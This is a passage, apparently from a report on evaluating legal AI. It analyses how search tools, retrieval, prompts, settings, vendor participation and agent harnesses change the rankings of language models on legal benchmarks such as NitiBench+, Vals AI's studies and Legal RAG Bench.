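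In the closed-book condition, a model received only the question and the date of the decision. In the open-book condition, it could also search the law without limit, using a tool that returned the ten best-matching sections for each query. The tool covered the law in force on the date of the decision, because the researchers had found that models scored lower when given the current text of a law that had changed since the case. In the third condition, the prompt contained the sections that the court had relied on. Every model received the same prompts and tool. Three language models graded each answer from 0 to 10 on the scale that Thai bar examiners use, and the median grade was used. An answer with the wrong verdict could get at most 4.

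Claude Fable 5.1 had the best open-book score, 7.78, just ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 7.68. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 6.39. Claude scored 7.40 from memory alone, higher than any open-weight model with the search tool.

Search raised the scores of 27 of the 33 models by 0.21 to 2.60 points. Most of the commercial models gained little because they could already recall a good deal of Thai law without it. Among the open-weight models, those that searched most gained most. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made about 18 searches per question and gained 2.60 points, while one of Google's small Gemma models made 1.2 and gained 0.24. Extra searching did not improve scores among the top models. Gemini 4 Hydrogen averaged 45.5 searches per question and scored 7.53, while Gemini 4 Argon averaged 7.6 and scored 7.54.

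The other six models, all open-weight, scored 0.08 to 0.31 points lower with the tool than without it. Four of them (Qwen3-8B, THaLLE, OpenThaiGPT and OpenThai 2.0 Legal) never searched. Typhoon-S searched on about one question in three. Pathumma searched 2.8 times per question but could not use what it found. The researchers suggest that for these models the tool only took up room in the prompt. That is plausible for the larger losses. The two smallest losses, of 0.08 points, are no bigger than the variation between repeated runs of the same model, so it is safer to say that those two models gained nothing.

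### Separating knowledge, search and application

The questions and grading stayed the same, so we can subtract one condition's score from another's. The table shows these differences for a strong model, a weak one, and the best open-weight model.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | 7.40 | 3.79 | 1.17 |
| Open book | 7.78 | 6.39 | 0.96 |
| Sources supplied | 8.04 | 6.38 | 2.57 |
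| Gain from the search tool (open minus closed) | +0.38 | +2.60 | −0.21 |
| Further gain from having the right sections (supplied minus open) | +0.26 | −0.01 | +1.61 |
| Marks still missing with the right sections (10 minus supplied) | 1.96 | 3.62 | 7.43 |

Claude can produce most of the law it needs without searching, so search adds little, and most of the marks it loses are for how it applies the law. DeepSeek produces much less of the law without searching, but search makes up the difference, and giving it the court's own sections doesn't help any further. Qwen3-8B would gain 1.61 points with the right sections but would still score only 2.57. A firm improving a system built on Qwen3-8B should replace the model before paying for a better database.

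These subtractions are approximate. A closed-book score also reflects how well the model applies what it remembers. The supplied sections show the model which provisions the court thought decisive, which even a perfect search engine wouldn't do, but a search can find useful provisions that the court never cited. Gemini 4 Carbon did slightly better with the search tool than with the court's sections, by 0.06 points, but this could be chance because most models answered each question only once. The Claude models also ran without extended thinking, which lets them work through a problem at length before answering, so these may not be their best scores.

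The commercial models' lead depends on the test condition. Claude Fable 5.1 leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 3.61 points closed book, by 1.39 open book (with the search tool) and by 1.66 with the law supplied in the prompt. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores higher than DeepSeek closed book (4.79 to 3.79) and with the law supplied (6.67 to 6.38), but DeepSeek scores higher open book (6.39 to 5.97). Either company could therefore truthfully advertise a win by choosing which condition to report.

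Testing under a single condition can also give the wrong idea of what legal training does. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its open-weight GLM 5.3 Flash further on legal material and sells the result as GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal. From memory, the legal version scored 0.17 points below the original, which makes the training look useless. But it scored 0.63 points above the original with the search tool, and 0.59 above with sources supplied. The training had made it search more and apply the law better, but had not increased its knowledge of Thai law. Extra legal training had the opposite effect on OpenThai 2.0 Legal, a Thai model. From memory, it scored about the same as the model it was built from, but it had stopped using the search tool, and its open-book score was 0.58 points lower.

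The Thai and American results seem to conflict on which models need search most. When it had to work from memory, the strongest model lost only 0.38 points out of 10 on *NitiBench+*, but about four-fifths of its passes in the American test by Drozdov and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from the marking. An American answer failed completely if it missed one required element or gave one bad link. With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 63.0% of the available marks without tools and 85.4% with them. The Thai scale mostly rewards reasoning, so a model can miss some of the sections the court used and still do well. The models differ too, and Claude Fable 5.1 is newer than Claude Opus 4.8. The measured benefit of search therefore depends partly on how strictly markers treat citations.

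### Switching search on and off for GPT-4o

In its 2025 test of chatbots on Australian law, Allens put its 30 questions to GPT-4o in ChatGPT both with web search on and with it off. GPT-4o did worse overall without search, but on some questions the web results seem to have made its answers worse.

The citations suggest why. For a contract question set in Parramatta, New South Wales, Gemini 2.0 relied mostly on a Canadian legal wiki, and its only primary source was an English case from 1962. GPT-4o invented citations only once, but 46% of its answers got just one of the three marks for citations. It tended to cite blog posts and law firms' websites without the case or statute behind them, or to name the right Act without the section. We would expect this from a model that searches the open web, where commentary on a case is often easier to find than the judgment. Search can replace an invented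 authority with a real but weak one, and a test that counts only invented cases would miss this problem.

Allens suggests that the step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's o1 may improve citation accuracy more than web search does. The test can't establish this, because o1 and GPT-4o differ in more than search. Testing o1 with and without search would have been more informative. So would testing the open-weight DeepSeek R1 both ways, because a firm that installs R1 on its own machines has to decide whether to add a search tool. Allens lists both search settings only for GPT-4o, so the models in its overall ranking don't all have the same search access.

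### Changing the search tool and keeping the model

The *Vals Web Search Index* (2026), from the AI testing company Vals AI, changed only the search tool and kept the model and the harness the same. It used 208 of the American legal research questions, along with 450 finance questions, and removed the specialist databases so that web search was the only source of outside information. It tested four commercial models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.5), each once with its own developer's search and once with Exa, an independent search service for AI agents.

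In finance, Exa raised scores by 6.5 points on average. In law, Vals AI found no detectable difference between Exa and the developers' own search (p = 0.86, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large). The result rules out a huge difference but not one of a few points. With both kinds of search, the models cited Justia, a free website of American law, most often, followed by Cornell University's site.

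If Exa does about as well as the developers' own search on American law, giving every model the same outside tool probably doesn't put the commercial ones at much of a disadvantage. The result may not hold for countries whose judgments are harder to find online. The index also includes no open-weight models, so it can't show whether they would use Exa equally well.

The index's headline ranking combines law and finance. GPT-5.6 Sol with a third tool, Keenable, came first with 49.1%. In law alone, the best combination was Claude Fable 5 with Anthropic's own search, at 49.0%. Keenable has the highest average on all ten types of legal question, but Vals AI ran it only with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the stronger models, while the averages for the other tools include all four models. The fair comparison is between the tools when used with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 49.1% with Keenable, 45.2% with Exa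 and 43.6% with OpenAI's own search, again for law and finance together.

Models can behave differently even in the same harness. The typical run with Exa made 12 searches per legal question, but GPT-5.6 Sol typically made 84 with Exa and about 100 with Keenable. Some of its Exa runs made more than 1,000 searches. A tool's score therefore depends partly on how the model uses it.

### Crossing retrievers with models

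Many legal products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software picks passages from a fixed collection and puts them in the prompt, instead of letting the model search freely. The software usually relies on an embedding model, which turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

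In *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) tested every combination of three embedding models and two language models. They wrote 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and split a reference book for judges into 4,876 passages. For each question, they marked one passage as containing the answer. They counted an answer as correct if it agreed with their own, and as grounded if the retrieved passages supported it.

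| Embedding model | Marked passage found | Correct: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct: GPT-5.2 | Grounded: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grounded: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder (Isaacus) | 86% | 95% | 93% | 95% | 97% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large (OpenAI) | 52% | 77% | 76% | 96% | 87% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 (Google) | 53% | 75% | 73% | 92% | 82% |

Replacing either general-purpose embedding model with Kanon 2 raised the share of correct answers by 17 to 20 percentage points, while switching language models changed it by only one or two. If testers had compared Gemini using Kanon 2 against GPT-5.2 using OpenAI's embedding model, Gemini would have scored 19 points higher, almost entirely because of the embedding model.

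Which language model scored higher on groundedness depended on the embedding model. GPT-5.2 was 9 or 10 points behind Gemini with the two general-purpose embedding models but 2 points ahead with Kanon, which could be chance. GPT-5.2 seems more likely to add unsupported material when the retrieved passages are poor. Giving every model the same search tool therefore isn't always enough for a fair test, since a weak tool may hurt one model more than another. Running the comparison with two tools would show whether the ranking holds.

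Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval matters more than the language model. This held in their Australian test, but they compared only two language models, both leading commercial ones of similar strength. On *NitiBench+*, where every model received the same sections, scores ranged from 1.90 to 8.04. If the Australian test had included a small open-weight model such as Qwen3-8B, the choice of language model would probably have mattered far more.

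Butler and Butler also have a financial interest in the result. They disclose that they founded Isaacus, the company that makes Kanon 2 and paid for the benchmark. Some of their choices could have unintentionally helped Kanon. They worded the questions to share as few words as possible with the passages, which favours whichever embedding model is best at matching legal meaning. They limited the length of the passages using Kanon's own method of counting text. They also compared a specialist legal product with two general-purpose ones. They have published the data and code, so a competitor can check the scores. Testing every combination is useful whichever model wins, but until somebody independent repeats the test with other questions and other legal embedding models, the size of Kanon's lead is best treated as a company's claim about its own product.

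### General models against legal products

Legal AI products combine a model with a database, hidden instructions and an interface for lawyers. Law firms want to know whether these products are worth paying for when ChatGPT can search the web. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT with three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and with lawyers from an American firm, who could use any research tool except generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions on American law, and Vals AI later dropped one because of an error. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%.

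The four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, the same as the average for the legal products. The legal products did better on sources, averaging 76% to ChatGPT's 70%, according to LawSites, a legal technology blog. Sources count for 40% of the total score, so this six-point lead adds 2.4 points, a large part of the four-point spread between the products.

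Vals AI credits the legal products' databases for their better sources. Some evidence supports this. ChatGPT searched the open web, while legal products often search only their own collections. ChatGPT had the better sources in only one category, questions that needed the latest information. One such question was how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. Colorado had just repealed its requirement. None of the legal products mentioned Colorado, while ChatGPT stated the current law correctly but cited only an article.

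Still, the products may also differ from ChatGPT in their language models and instructions, so the study can't show how much of the six points came from the databases. Midpage can connect to ChatGPT, and running ChatGPT with and without that connection would come much closer to isolating the database's effect.

Each question named the jurisdiction whose law the products should search, which did part of the research for them. The products also behaved differently when a search failed. On eight questions ChatGPT reported that it couldn't find the right document, but it often answered from memory anyway and earned some of the marks. Midpage also failed to find the documents for eight questions. Giving credit for partial answers favours answering from memory, though a lawyer may prefer "not found" to an answer with no source.

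### Who was missing

The biggest sellers of legal research did not appear in the results. According to LawSites, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in. A third large company, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Vals AI tests a product only with its maker's permission and lets the maker withdraw before the results come out. The same rule applied to its first report on legal products, in February 2025. After that report was written, LexisNexis withdrew from three tasks, and Harvey and vLex each withdrew from one.

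This rule gets testers the companies' cooperation and access to their APIs, but it can distort the results. Suppose four hypothetical products score 78%, 76%, 74% and 60%, and the maker of the lowest-scoring one withdraws. The published average rises from 72% to 76%, and readers conclude that legal products are better than they are. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened in 2025, because a company may withdraw for reasons other than a bad score. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) suggests that a well-known brand has more to lose from coming second, even by one point. Companies also complain that results are out of date when they appear. Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025 and published the results in October, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* expected vendors to object to the delay.

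Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer. Blind marking limits the harm this could do to the scores, but it doesn't affect who takes part. A testing company could reduce the problem by announcing the participants before the test and listing every later withdrawal, as the February report did. It could go further and let companies comment on their results but not remove them.

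*Hallucination-Free?* (2024) put over 200 legal queries to GPT-4 and to products from the market leaders, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and checked the answers by hand. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool 42%. The legal products hallucinated less than GPT-4, but still often. These figures are far too old to guide a purchase now, but they show how much legal products can differ, so the three smaller companies in the 2025 study can't represent the whole market.

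### Single prompts and products built for more

A common objection to these studies is that nobody uses a legal product by typing one question and accepting the first answer. Vals AI promises to test products the way their makers designed them to be used, but it sent each question as a single prompt with no follow-ups, through an API wherever one existed, and used none of the products' special workflows. It acknowledges that lawyers don't do research this way. Artificial Lawyer similarly points out that question-and-answer tests don't measure how legal products connect to a firm's documents and manage its work.

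The objection is strongest for large tasks. On the one question that required a survey of all 50 states, Counsel Stack ran out of time, and Alexi gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source. ChatGPT gave a complete answer but cited only a few public sources. Vals AI expects a workflow designed for such surveys to do much better. The objection is weaker for narrow questions, such as whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate non-profit organisations, which a research product should be able to answer from one prompt. Single prompts also put ChatGPT at a disadvantage, since its users can ask follow-up questions.

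Allens avoided the problem by leaving Harvey, CoCounsel and Lexis+ AI out of its published benchmark. It reasoned that single prompts might not show such products at their best, and that some of them use several models for different tasks. That is fair to the vendors but doesn't help a firm decide what to buy. A more useful test would run the same unpublished questions twice. In the first run, every product gets the same single prompt. In the second, an experienced user of each product, including ChatGPT, spends, say, 20 minutes on each question, using whatever follow-ups, filters and workflows the product offers. If a legal product beats ChatGPT only in the second run, the firm knows that it is paying for the workflow, which its lawyers will have to learn to use.

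## Should every model get the same prompt and settings?

Giving every model the same prompt and settings isn't always fair, though most legal comparisons do it. Models respond differently to the same wording, and the same setting can restrict one model more than another.

### Three rules for prompts

The simplest rule is to give every model the same wording. Hemrajani did this, and so did Allens with its common opening prompt. This approach takes little work, other people can repeat it, and nobody can accuse the tester of writing a better prompt for a favourite.

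An equal-effort rule lets the wording differ between models but requires the tester to spend the same number of hours or revisions on each model's prompt. This doesn't guarantee equally good prompts, because someone who has used ChatGPT for three years will probably write a better prompt for it in an afternoon than for Qwen. Breaking the rule can change a ranking even if nobody means to cheat. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) changed the rankings of embedding models by giving one its best prompt and leaving the others with their defaults.

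The third rule is to find the best prompt for each model. The tester keeps revising the prompt until the model's score on practice questions stops rising, then uses that prompt once on the real test. One model may need two attempts and another twenty. The practice questions have to be separate from the test questions.

Giving every model the same prompt can still favor one of them if the tester developed the prompt using that model's answers. Suppose a tester writes a contract-review prompt while looking at Claude's answers. The answers omit clause numbers, so the tester adds a line asking for them. They also hedge, so the tester adds a line requiring a firm conclusion. After six such revisions, the prompt corrects Claude's faults but may leave Llama's uncorrected. Requiring a firm conclusion could even make Llama's answers worse if they were already overconfident.

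Several studies have measured the advantage a model gets from prompts developed on it, though not on legal questions. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) developed prompts on DeepSeek-V3 and then tested them on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The prompts usually helped all three models, but they helped DeepSeek most, and on one task GPT-4.1 did worse than with the original prompt. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), four models gained 3.5 points on average from prompts based on their own work and 1.3 points from prompts based on another model's. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts borrowed from another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average.

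An advantage of about two points for the model used to develop the prompt won't make up for a large gap in performance, but it can change the ranking of models with similar scores. Researchers running a legal study should at least name the model on which they developed the prompt. It would be better to develop one prompt on a commercial model and another on an open-weight model, then run both on every model.

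### How two prompts can produce two winners

Suppose two models answer the same legal questions under two prompts, with these invented scores:

| | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 70 | 64 | A, by 6 |
| Prompt 2 | 60 | 68 | B, by 8 |
| Average of the two prompts | 65 | 66 | B, by 1 |
| Each model's better prompt | 70 | 68 | A, by 2 |

A tester who used only Prompt 1 would report that A won comfortably. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proposes measuring this problem with the wording spread, which is one model's largest lead over the other under any wording minus its smallest, counting a deficit as a negative lead. Here A's lead ranges from +6 to −8, so the spread is 14 points, and a six-point lead under one wording is little evidence that A is better.

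The right row depends on how people will use the model. A firm that builds one prompt into its software should look at each model's better prompt. If 200 lawyers will each type their own request, the average is more relevant, and the worst case, where B leads by 64 to 60, may be too.

The better-prompt comparison also assumes that the firm can tell which prompt is better. If its practice questions wrongly favour Prompt 2 for A, the firm will buy a model that could score 70 and use it with a prompt that scores 60.

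### Nine small models, five ways of asking

*Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (Vaddi, 2026) tested seven open-weight models and two cheap commercial ones, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on three legal tasks. In ContractNLI, the model decides whether a contract clause supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. In CaseHOLD, it picks the correct holding (the legal point a court decided) from five options. In the third task, it reads the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case and lists the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that the state violated.

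Vaddi tested each model with five types of prompt. The direct prompt contained the text, the question and the required answer format. The few-shot prompt added three solved examples. The chain-of-thought prompt told the model to work through the problem step by step. The last two prompts added passages retrieved from the benchmark's training data, one by matching keywords and the other by matching meaning. With nine models, three tasks and three samples of questions, Vaddi ran 405 experiments for only $62.

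The table gives average accuracy over the three tasks for five of the models, with each model's rank among the nine in brackets.

| Model | Direct | Few-shot | Step by step | Passages found by keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-A3B (open-weight) | 50.3% (1st) | 52.1% (1st) | 39.3% (3rd) | 45.3% (2nd) |
| GPT-4o mini (commercial) | 49.8% (2nd) | 49.9% (2nd) | 42.5% (2nd) | 47.1% (1st) |
| Qwen2.5-7B (open-weight) | 45.2% (3rd) | 46.8% (3rd) | 32.5% (6th) | 44.5% (3rd) |
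| Claude 3.5 Haiku (commercial) | 35.8% (7th) | 33.9% (7th) | 44.5% (1st) | 31.3% (7th) |
| Nemotron-9B (open-weight) | 11.1% (9th) | 13.9% (9th) | 25.1% (9th) | 18.9% (9th) |

The ranking changed with the prompt. An open-weight model came first with the direct prompt, but the two commercial models took the top two places with the step-by-step prompt. That prompt caused most of the change. With the other four prompts, the same three models always took the top three places, and Nemotron always came last.

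The effect of step-by-step prompting also depended on the task. It raised average accuracy on ContractNLI from 57.0% to 65.5% but lowered it on CaseHOLD from 53.7% to 37.7%. On CaseHOLD, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 64.9% to 27.7%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 34.3% to 53.7%, moving from eighth place to first. Vaddi suggests that Haiku keeps to the answer format during a long explanation, while other models stop following it.

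The marking may partly explain this. When a response contained several valid labels and no cleaner match, the software that extracted answers took the first label. A model that discussed options A to D before choosing E could therefore have been marked as answering A. The step-by-step prompt also had a limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 128 for the direct prompt. Nemotron's accuracy on ContractNLI rose from 10.1% to 54.4% with the step-by-step prompt. Many of its answers on that task contained no readable label, so the higher limit may have helped it more than the instruction to reason.

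Vaddi used one template per strategy and didn't tune it for each model, but the published scores allow a rough estimate of how the models would rank if each used its best strategy. Averaged over all five strategies, Haiku comes seventh. It comes fifth if every model uses the one strategy that suits it best overall, and third if every model uses its best strategy for each task. Qwen3-A3B comes first in both of these cases. The scores in both cases are slightly inflated for every model because the strategies are chosen using the test questions.

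### Where wording matters less

Big differences between models usually survive a change of wording. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, had 15 models summarise 850 EU laws with three prompts. One was generic. The second cast the model as a consultant who specialises in summarising legal texts, and the third asked for four sections modelled on the official summaries. Some models moved by as many as seven places, but the strongest and weakest groups stayed the same. A typical model's score varied by 0.034 across the prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. (The paper gives the generic prompt as "Translate the following text", presumably a slip for "Summarise".)

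The most detailed prompt gave the highest average scores. That prompt copied the format of the official summaries, and the scoring compared each model's summary with the official one, so part of the gain may come from matching the format.

Wording mattered even less for the eight reasoning models tested in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026). Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. The LSAT, the American law school admission test, has multiple-choice questions on logic and reading and requires no legal knowledge. Ku compared a bare question, a prompt describing an expert instructor's method, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. On 1,037 older questions, no model's accuracy changed significantly. GPT-5, for example, stayed between 98.6% and 98.8%.

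When scores are this high, though, a tiny change can decide first place. On the newest test, which has 77 questions, Kimi K2 Thinking had the only perfect score with the bare question, and DeepSeek-R1 had the only perfect score with each of the other prompts. The two models were never more than three questions apart. Even if multiple-choice scores are stable, wording may still matter for drafting or advice, where the model also has to decide what to include.

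Studies outside law have gone further and fitted prompts to each model. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven general and medical benchmarks, using software to build and compare prompts on data separate from the test questions. When each model used its best prompting method, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On one of these, OpenAI's o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% before the change, and Claude led by 80.6% to 78.4% afterward.

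The small open-weight Qwen3 4B gained 12.6 points on average, while o3 Mini, the only reasoning model, gained 2.3. A single plain prompt may therefore underrate small open-weight models especially. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average across all models from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the more elaborate methods reached 66.3%. Legal testers may therefore get most of the benefit from that one instruction, although Vaddi's CaseHOLD results are a reason to try it on practice questions first.

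In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) found larger changes when software revised the instructions separately for each of five models on eight tasks. The rankings before and after revision had an average correlation of only 0.23. On a school mathematics test, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters rose to first place. Each optimisation ran only once, so some of the changes in rank may be chance. GPT-4o suggested all the revisions, which may suit some models better than others. The study also included no reasoning models, but newer models can change places too. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite overtook two models that had beaten it before optimisation.

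Automatic revision makes equal effort easy to define, since every model can have the same number of rounds. The difficulty for lawyers is having enough questions. Sadjoli and colleagues checked each revision on up to 100 validation examples, whereas the whole Allens benchmark has 30 questions. A firm with so few questions would do better to write three reasonable prompts in advance, run them all, and publish every score.

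Wording can also affect whether a model uses its tools. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave six open-weight models questions about molecules and a tool that could compute the answers. For a typical pair of models, the spread across wordings was 17 percentage points when the models had to call the tool themselves, and 2 points when the tool's output was already in the prompt. Some wordings led some models to skip the tool. Similarly, in an open-book legal test, a request to "advise the client" might prompt fewer searches than a request to "find the authorities".

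### The same settings in a Romanian test

Settings raise the same problem as prompts. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) gave six models descriptions of 15 proposed changes to Romanian law and asked them to write the official memorandum explaining the reasons for each change. All six received the same prompt and wrote five versions for each proposal. A language model acting as judge then compared the results with the real memorandums on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 4.63 or 4.64 for overall closeness to the real memorandum, while the three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.00.

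Lucau and Voicu set the temperature to 0.3. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and at a temperature of 1 the software draws from those probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures raise the probability of the most likely token, and at 0 the software always picks it. If the candidates are "liable" at 60% and "negligent" at 40%, a temperature of 0.3 changes the probabilities to about 79% and 21%.

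The GPT-5 models don't accept a temperature setting, so they ran at OpenAI's default while Claude and the Llamas ran at 0.3. Using the same temperature for every model wouldn't have guaranteed the same conditions, because its effect depends on the model's probabilities for the next word. A setting of 0.3 changes almost nothing when a model gives one word a 99% probability, but it changes a lot when two words have similar probabilities. A developer may also have tuned its model to work best at a particular temperature.

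*MÖVE* kept each model's default instead, which suits a test of products as sold. For a test under identical conditions, it is better to set the same values for every model, if they all accept them. If one doesn't, the tester can run the others at both those values and their defaults. If Claude and the Llamas had scored the same at 0.3 as at their defaults, readers wouldn't need to worry about the mismatch in settings.

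All six models in the Romanian test could write up to 8,192 tokens, but the commercial models wrote about 5,500 to 8,600 characters and the Llamas only about 2,900 to 3,200. Longer memoranda tended to get higher closeness scores, with a correlation of 0.56. They may have scored higher because they covered more of the real arguments, or because the judge favoured length. Asking every model for, say, 800 words would have helped to separate the two explanations.

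A low output limit also leaves reasoning models less room for their answers, because their thinking usually counts towards the limit. In *MÖVE*, thinking made up 9.5% of the output of the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B and 88.9% of the output of Qwen3 4B. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and the same proportions, GPT-OSS would have about 1,850 tokens left for its answer and Qwen about 230. *MÖVE* therefore allowed 8,192 tokens for reasoning models and at most 2,048 for the others, which made the room left for answers more similar across models.

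### Documents that don't fit

A shared context window can also be less equal than it looks. Vaddi capped every model at 8,192 tokens, although their own windows ranged from 32,000 to 200,000. The cap gives every model a similar amount of text, which suits a test of how well models reason about a short passage, but it removes an advantage that a buyer would get from a larger window. Human rights cases in the benchmark average about 4,500 tokens, so many fit, but Vaddi notes that full-length documents might produce a different ranking. The same 8,192 tokens may also hold more Romanian for one model than for another, because developers split text into tokens differently.

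*MÖVE* uses each model's own context window and cuts off the end of any document that doesn't fit. The EU laws in the test average 13,689 words. EuroLLM 9B has a window of about 4,000 tokens, part of which the testers reserve for the answer, so it receives less than a quarter of an average law. This fairly represents what a user would get by pasting the law into EuroLLM, but it is a poor test of how well EuroLLM summarises. A firm could avoid the cutoff by splitting the law into parts and having the model summarise each one.

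On question answering, models with context windows of 8,000 tokens or fewer averaged 0.570, against 0.659 for the rest. Most of the short-window models were small and older, which probably explains more of the gap than truncation does, because they also did worse on passages of a few hundred words, which fit easily in their windows.

The tester should check that a shortened legal document still contains the part needed for the answer. If the termination clause is on page 40 and every model sees only the first 20 pages, a question about termination can't test how well any of them reads the clause.

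### Can two different models isolate reasoning?

Lucau and Voicu included two GPT-5 models to isolate the effect of reasoning: GPT-5 Mini, which reasons before it answers, and GPT-5 Chat, which doesn't. The two tied on overall closeness, at 4.63. Mini covered more of the official arguments, scoring 4.64 to Chat's 4.37. It also scored slightly higher on factual accuracy, 4.40 to 4.25, though that gap could be due to chance. Lucau and Voicu conclude that reasoning makes the memoranda more complete without improving their overall quality, and that the models' knowledge of the subject limits them.

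The comparison can't support this conclusion, because the two models may differ in more than reasoning. OpenAI hasn't disclosed their sizes, but the name suggests that Mini is the smaller one. Suppose reasoning adds 0.3 points and Mini's smaller size lowers the score by 0.3. The models would tie, and reasoning would look useless even though it had made up for the difference in size. Differences in training could also raise or lower either model's score. The tie is still useful to a buyer choosing between the two.

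Ku used a cleaner design, switching thinking on and off within the same model. On the 1,037 older LSAT questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8% with thinking and 95.5% without. It got 38 questions right only with thinking and three only without. Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9% with thinking and 95.4% without. Its gain came almost entirely from the logic questions, while its reading comprehension barely changed. Even this design has a limit, since a model trained to think first may do worse without thinking than a model trained to answer immediately.

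Only those two of Ku's eight models let users turn thinking off, and both were commercial. Some open-weight models also allow this, such as Qwen3-8B, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran with its thinking mode off. A legal tester could therefore run one commercial and one open-weight model, each with thinking on and off, to see whether thinking changes the gap between them.

Many reasoning models have several levels of effort instead of an on/off switch. Two companies' models set to "high" may do different amounts of thinking, because each company decides what "high" means. It is more informative to test each model at its default and highest levels, and to report how many tokens it used each time.

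## How should time, tools and cost be matched when models work as agents?

An agent is a model that works through an assignment in many steps, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last. Besides reasoning effort, agents can vary in how many documents they open, how often they search and when they stop, so two agents with the same assignment can differ more than tenfold in cost. A tester has to choose which of these differences to allow, which to limit and which only to record.

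### How an agent does a legal assignment

*Harvey LAB*, a guide to a legal benchmark by the testing company Mercor, describes one such assignment. A partner wants a memo for the deal team and the board on a fictional $458 million acquisition. The agent gets eight important contracts, mixed with files that may not matter, such as an annual report and a deferred pay plan. It has to find the clauses that apply when a company changes owner, assess the risk to the deal and recommend next steps.

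The model can only produce text, so software called a harness carries out the actions. The harness sends the model the partner's request and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as one to open the first contract. The harness opens the file and sends back the text, and the model chooses its next action. After reading the contracts, the agent might search the other files for "change of control", run a short program to add up the payments at risk, draft the memo, check it against the contracts and correct it. The harness also controls what happens when a tool call fails, when the conversation outgrows the context window, and when the run goes on too long.

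### How a harness can change the winner

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses that accept any company's models. It also tested Claude in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, and GPT in OpenAI's, Codex. The tasks were general computer work, not law. The table shows how many of 63 hard command-line tasks each of two models completed.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Leader |
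|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | Claude, by 5 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | GPT, by 8 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | GPT, by 11 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | GPT, by 19 |
| The developer's own | 31 | 35 | GPT, by 4 |

Claude's lead in OpenHands could be chance, but chance is a poor explanation for a swing from 5 tasks ahead to 19 behind.

The run records show several causes. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failed action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs hung on a command that never finished. GPT sets its own time limits on most commands, which probably helps it in PI. When a model reaches its output limit in the middle of a step, PI ends the run, while openJiuwen prompts the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them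 later earned some credit.

A developer's own harness wasn't reliably the best one for its model. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the three sets of tasks, but Codex never did so for GPT.

Other researchers have found smaller effects. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared Claude, GPT and Kimi on AI research tasks in Claude Code, in each developer's own harness and in an open-source one, and the three models ranked in the same order in all of them. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that the gap between the best and worst models was about five times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. But that estimate uses one average effect for each harness, so it can't detect a harness that helps GPT and hurts Claude. Changing the harness probably won't lift a weak model above a strong one, but it can reorder models with similar scores.

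In legal work, Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, added legal checklists, reference material and checking tools to general-purpose harnesses without changing the models. The share of marking criteria that the agents met rose by 13.8, 10.2 and 7.4 percentage points for three levels of model, and the level with the highest score before the additions gained the least. The gain may be smaller on new matters because Geng and Liu developed the additions partly from failures on the same benchmark, although they barred the system from copying answers or case facts.

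### One harness, several or both

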